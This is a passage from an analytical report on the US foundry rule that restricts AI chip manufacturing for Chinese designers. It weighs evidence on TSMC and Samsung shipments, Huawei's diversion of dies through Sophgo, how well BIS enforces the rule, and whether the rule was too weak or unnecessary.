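There also appears to be no public case against a foundry or OSAT for breaking the foundry rule itself. BIS does bring other cases in the chip industry, such as one against the German engineering company Exyte that didn't involve foundries' checks on customers. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that BIS fined Exyte $1.5 million in January 2026 after its Shanghai affiliate admitted causing illegal transfers worth about $2.8 million.

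The lack of cases could mean that foundries are complying, as Moolenaar believes, or that BIS has not detected violations. The doubt over the license requirement after May 2025 would also have made a case harder to bring. BIS has records that could help settle the matter, including the license applications for presumed chips, the foundries' quarterly reports and the completed know-your-customer forms. Elizabeth Warren requested these in her July 2026 letter. The law requires the department to give her such information, but none of it appears to be public.

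### Chinese AI chips made abroad since January 2025

Foreign foundries continued to make AI chips for Chinese designers. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that some of these designers could use TSMC's 7 nanometer process until November 19, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Reuters could not verify the arrangements. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that names Baidu's AI chip business Kunlun and TikTok owner ByteDance among Samsung's Chinese customers. Some Chinese companies had been receiving chips without a license after independent packaging and test companies confirmed that the chips were not restricted.

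None of this proves that the foundries shipped restricted chips. A Chinese AI chip can be slow enough to fall outside 3A090.a, and an approved OSAT could lawfully attest to its transistor count. The halt in shipments since November 19 also affects smartphone chips, so it is not a sign of past violations. The Financial Times could not establish how many shipments had stopped.

There is still reason for suspicion, because a data center chip that passes on its transistor count can easily be a restricted one. Baidu's second Kunlun chip, a 7 nanometer part from 2021, is advertised at 256 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,048. At that TPP, it falls under 3A090.a if its die is 345 square millimeters or smaller. To pass on a transistor count calculated from density at 7 nanometers, its die would have to be smaller than about 330 square millimeters, so if it ever passed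 that way, it was restricted.

It may never have done so. 박 doesn't say which Kunlun chips Samsung was making, and Samsung could have read the advertised speed, which would have prevented it from relying on the count. Still, the calculation shows that even an honest packager's attestation is weak evidence that a Chinese data center chip is unrestricted.

Estimates of Huawei's chip supply show no sign of another case like Sophgo's, but they can't rule one out. In an August letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites Commerce Department testimony that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in China in 2025. The letter doesn't explain how the department arrived at this number. Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei's shipments for that year at 805,000, about four times as many.

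If both figures are right, about 600,000 of the processors that Huawei shipped in 2025 contained dies from somewhere else. Those dies could have come from the 2.9 million that Huawei reportedly got through Sophgo, so they are not clear evidence of continuing diversion. Even if all 1.3 million processors from 2024 and 2025 had used two TSMC dies each, Huawei would have needed only about 2.6 million. The official and analysts' figures also may not count the same thing, since a processor can ship many months after its dies are made.

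Taking chips apart doesn't show whether diversion continued after the rule. TechInsights could identify TSMC as the maker of a die in the Ascend 910C, but a die from the Sophgo stock would look the same as one TSMC had made for another front company in 2025.

### The case that the rule is too weak

Critics can point out that some Chinese designers still had access to 7 nanometer production. If the rule was meant to keep Chinese companies from making powerful AI chips at TSMC and Samsung, a transistor limit that many such chips could meet was a poor way to do it. BIS came close to conceding this in November 2026, when it stopped letting these designers rely on the transistor count, although its summary of the change mentions no restricted chip that had been cleared that way.

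BIS has now fixed this particular weakness, but the fix took 22 months and doesn't help with designers whose performance figures the foundry must still take on trust. TSMC evidently takes that risk seriously. The Straits Times reports that the company's new guidance extends the checks on owners, packagers and shipping routes to intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. Companies in most of those places can attest to their own chips.

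A front company in one of these places faces more obstacles than Sophgo did. It needs a local headquarters, no visible Chinese parent, and a history that can withstand questions about its staff and orders. Its false data sheet would also be evidence against it later. These obstacles should deter small smugglers, but they are less likely to deter a buyer like Huawei, which was prepared to spend roughly $500 million on wafers.

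The approved companies have reason to be careful because BIS can fine them and remove them from its lists. For Nvidia or ASE, a single front company's business would hardly be worth that risk. The lists protect less well against honest mistakes, such as an OSAT attesting to a package design that the customer later changes.

BIS may also lack the capacity to enforce the rule. In April 2026, it said it needed more time to process designers' applications. Having fallen behind on these applications, it may also struggle to find companies that are evading the rule. Lin and Harithas's doubts about BIS's capacity are weaker evidence about the foundry rule, because most of their examples concern national quotas for AI chips under the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. A handful of foundries is much easier to supervise than thousands of data centers.

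Under the rule, a Chinese company could no longer do what Sophgo had done. In June 2026, two senators wrote that controls a company can get around by placing an order with TSMC "offer no meaningful protection", Reuters reported (Nellis, 2026). As a judgment on the rule, that is too strong. Warren's letter quotes a Politico report that the enforcement gap "may be allowing an unknown number" of advanced chips to reach Beijing. She and the senators had good reason to worry about the gap, but the quoted wording is not evidence that any chips were shipped.

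### The case that foundries had already closed the route

The opposite criticism is that BIS wrote the rule for a problem that had largely gone away. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, three months before the rule, and according to Moolenaar's letter, TSMC has also cut ties with other companies over similar concerns. In November 2024 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips made at 7 nanometers or below to Chinese customers. TSMC also had a possible billion-dollar penalty pending, which gave it a strong reason to be wary of Chinese AI chips even without a new regulation.

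TSMC has also been stricter than the rule requires. Besides avoiding packaging plants in China, it has generally limited the affected Chinese designers to its 28 and 40 nanometer processes since November 2026, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. The presumption doesn't apply to these older, planar processes.

But the route was evidently not closed, or did not stay closed, if Chinese designers were using TSMC's 7 nanometer process until November 2026. The rule itself may have helped reopen it. A foundry that had been refusing Chinese AI orders out of caution now had an official test, and could defend shipping any chip that passed. The dates of these orders would show whether they stopped in late 2024 and resumed under the rule, but nobody has published them.

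TSMC's caution is also weak evidence of how other foundries will behave. Samsung had Baidu and ByteDance as customers, and it wants new business more than TSMC does. Caution can fade, but a regulation will still be there after the investigation ends, and it gives a compliance department something to cite when a salesperson wants to accept an order.

Taiwanese law has not been a substitute for the US rule. In June 2026, Taiwan did not treat unauthorized exports of AI chips to China as a crime, according to *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (The Business Times, 2026). By November, its economics ministry was planning to align Taiwan's controls with the US foreign direct product rule (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). Until it does, US law remains TSMC's main legal reason to refuse such an order.

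On balance, the claim that the rule was unnecessary is weaker than the claim that it was too lenient. TSMC had closed the route to Sophgo, but there is no sign that every foundry had closed it to every Chinese AI chip designer, and the rule's first version didn't close it either.

### Why the rule's effect is hard to isolate

Any one of four changes could explain why Sophgo received no more dies. TSMC dropped Sophgo in October 2024, BIS restricted HBM in December, and in January 2025 BIS issued the foundry rule and added Sophgo to the Entity List on the same day. The Entity List restrictions alone would be enough, because they cover even harmless chips made for Sophgo.

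Comparing orders from unlisted Chinese designers before and after January 2025 would be more informative, because the Entity List can't be the cause of changes at companies it doesn't cover. Only the foundries and perhaps BIS have the necessary order data. Other controls would still complicate the comparison. For about six weeks in autumn 2025, for example, the Entity List also covered many subsidiaries of listed companies, until BIS suspended the change.

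Detection also takes time. Sophgo's dies were in circulation for a year or more before TechInsights found one, and it did so only because Huawei had used the die in a product outsiders could buy. If another front company took delivery of dies in 2026, they might not turn up until 2027 or later, or might never turn up if Huawei kept the processors in its own data centers.

In 2024 and 2025, Huawei's stock of TSMC dies hid any effect the rule had on its production. As that stock runs out, Huawei's output should become a better test of the rule. If Huawei ships many more processors than Chinese factories can supply, the extra dies must come from abroad. But Chinese factories are also expanding. Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, is reportedly in line to take over some of SMIC's contracts to make AI chips for Huawei, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank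 (FDD 2026). Analysts who underestimate Hua Hong's production could mistake Chinese dies for smuggled ones, while those who overestimate it could miss another case of diversion like Sophgo's.
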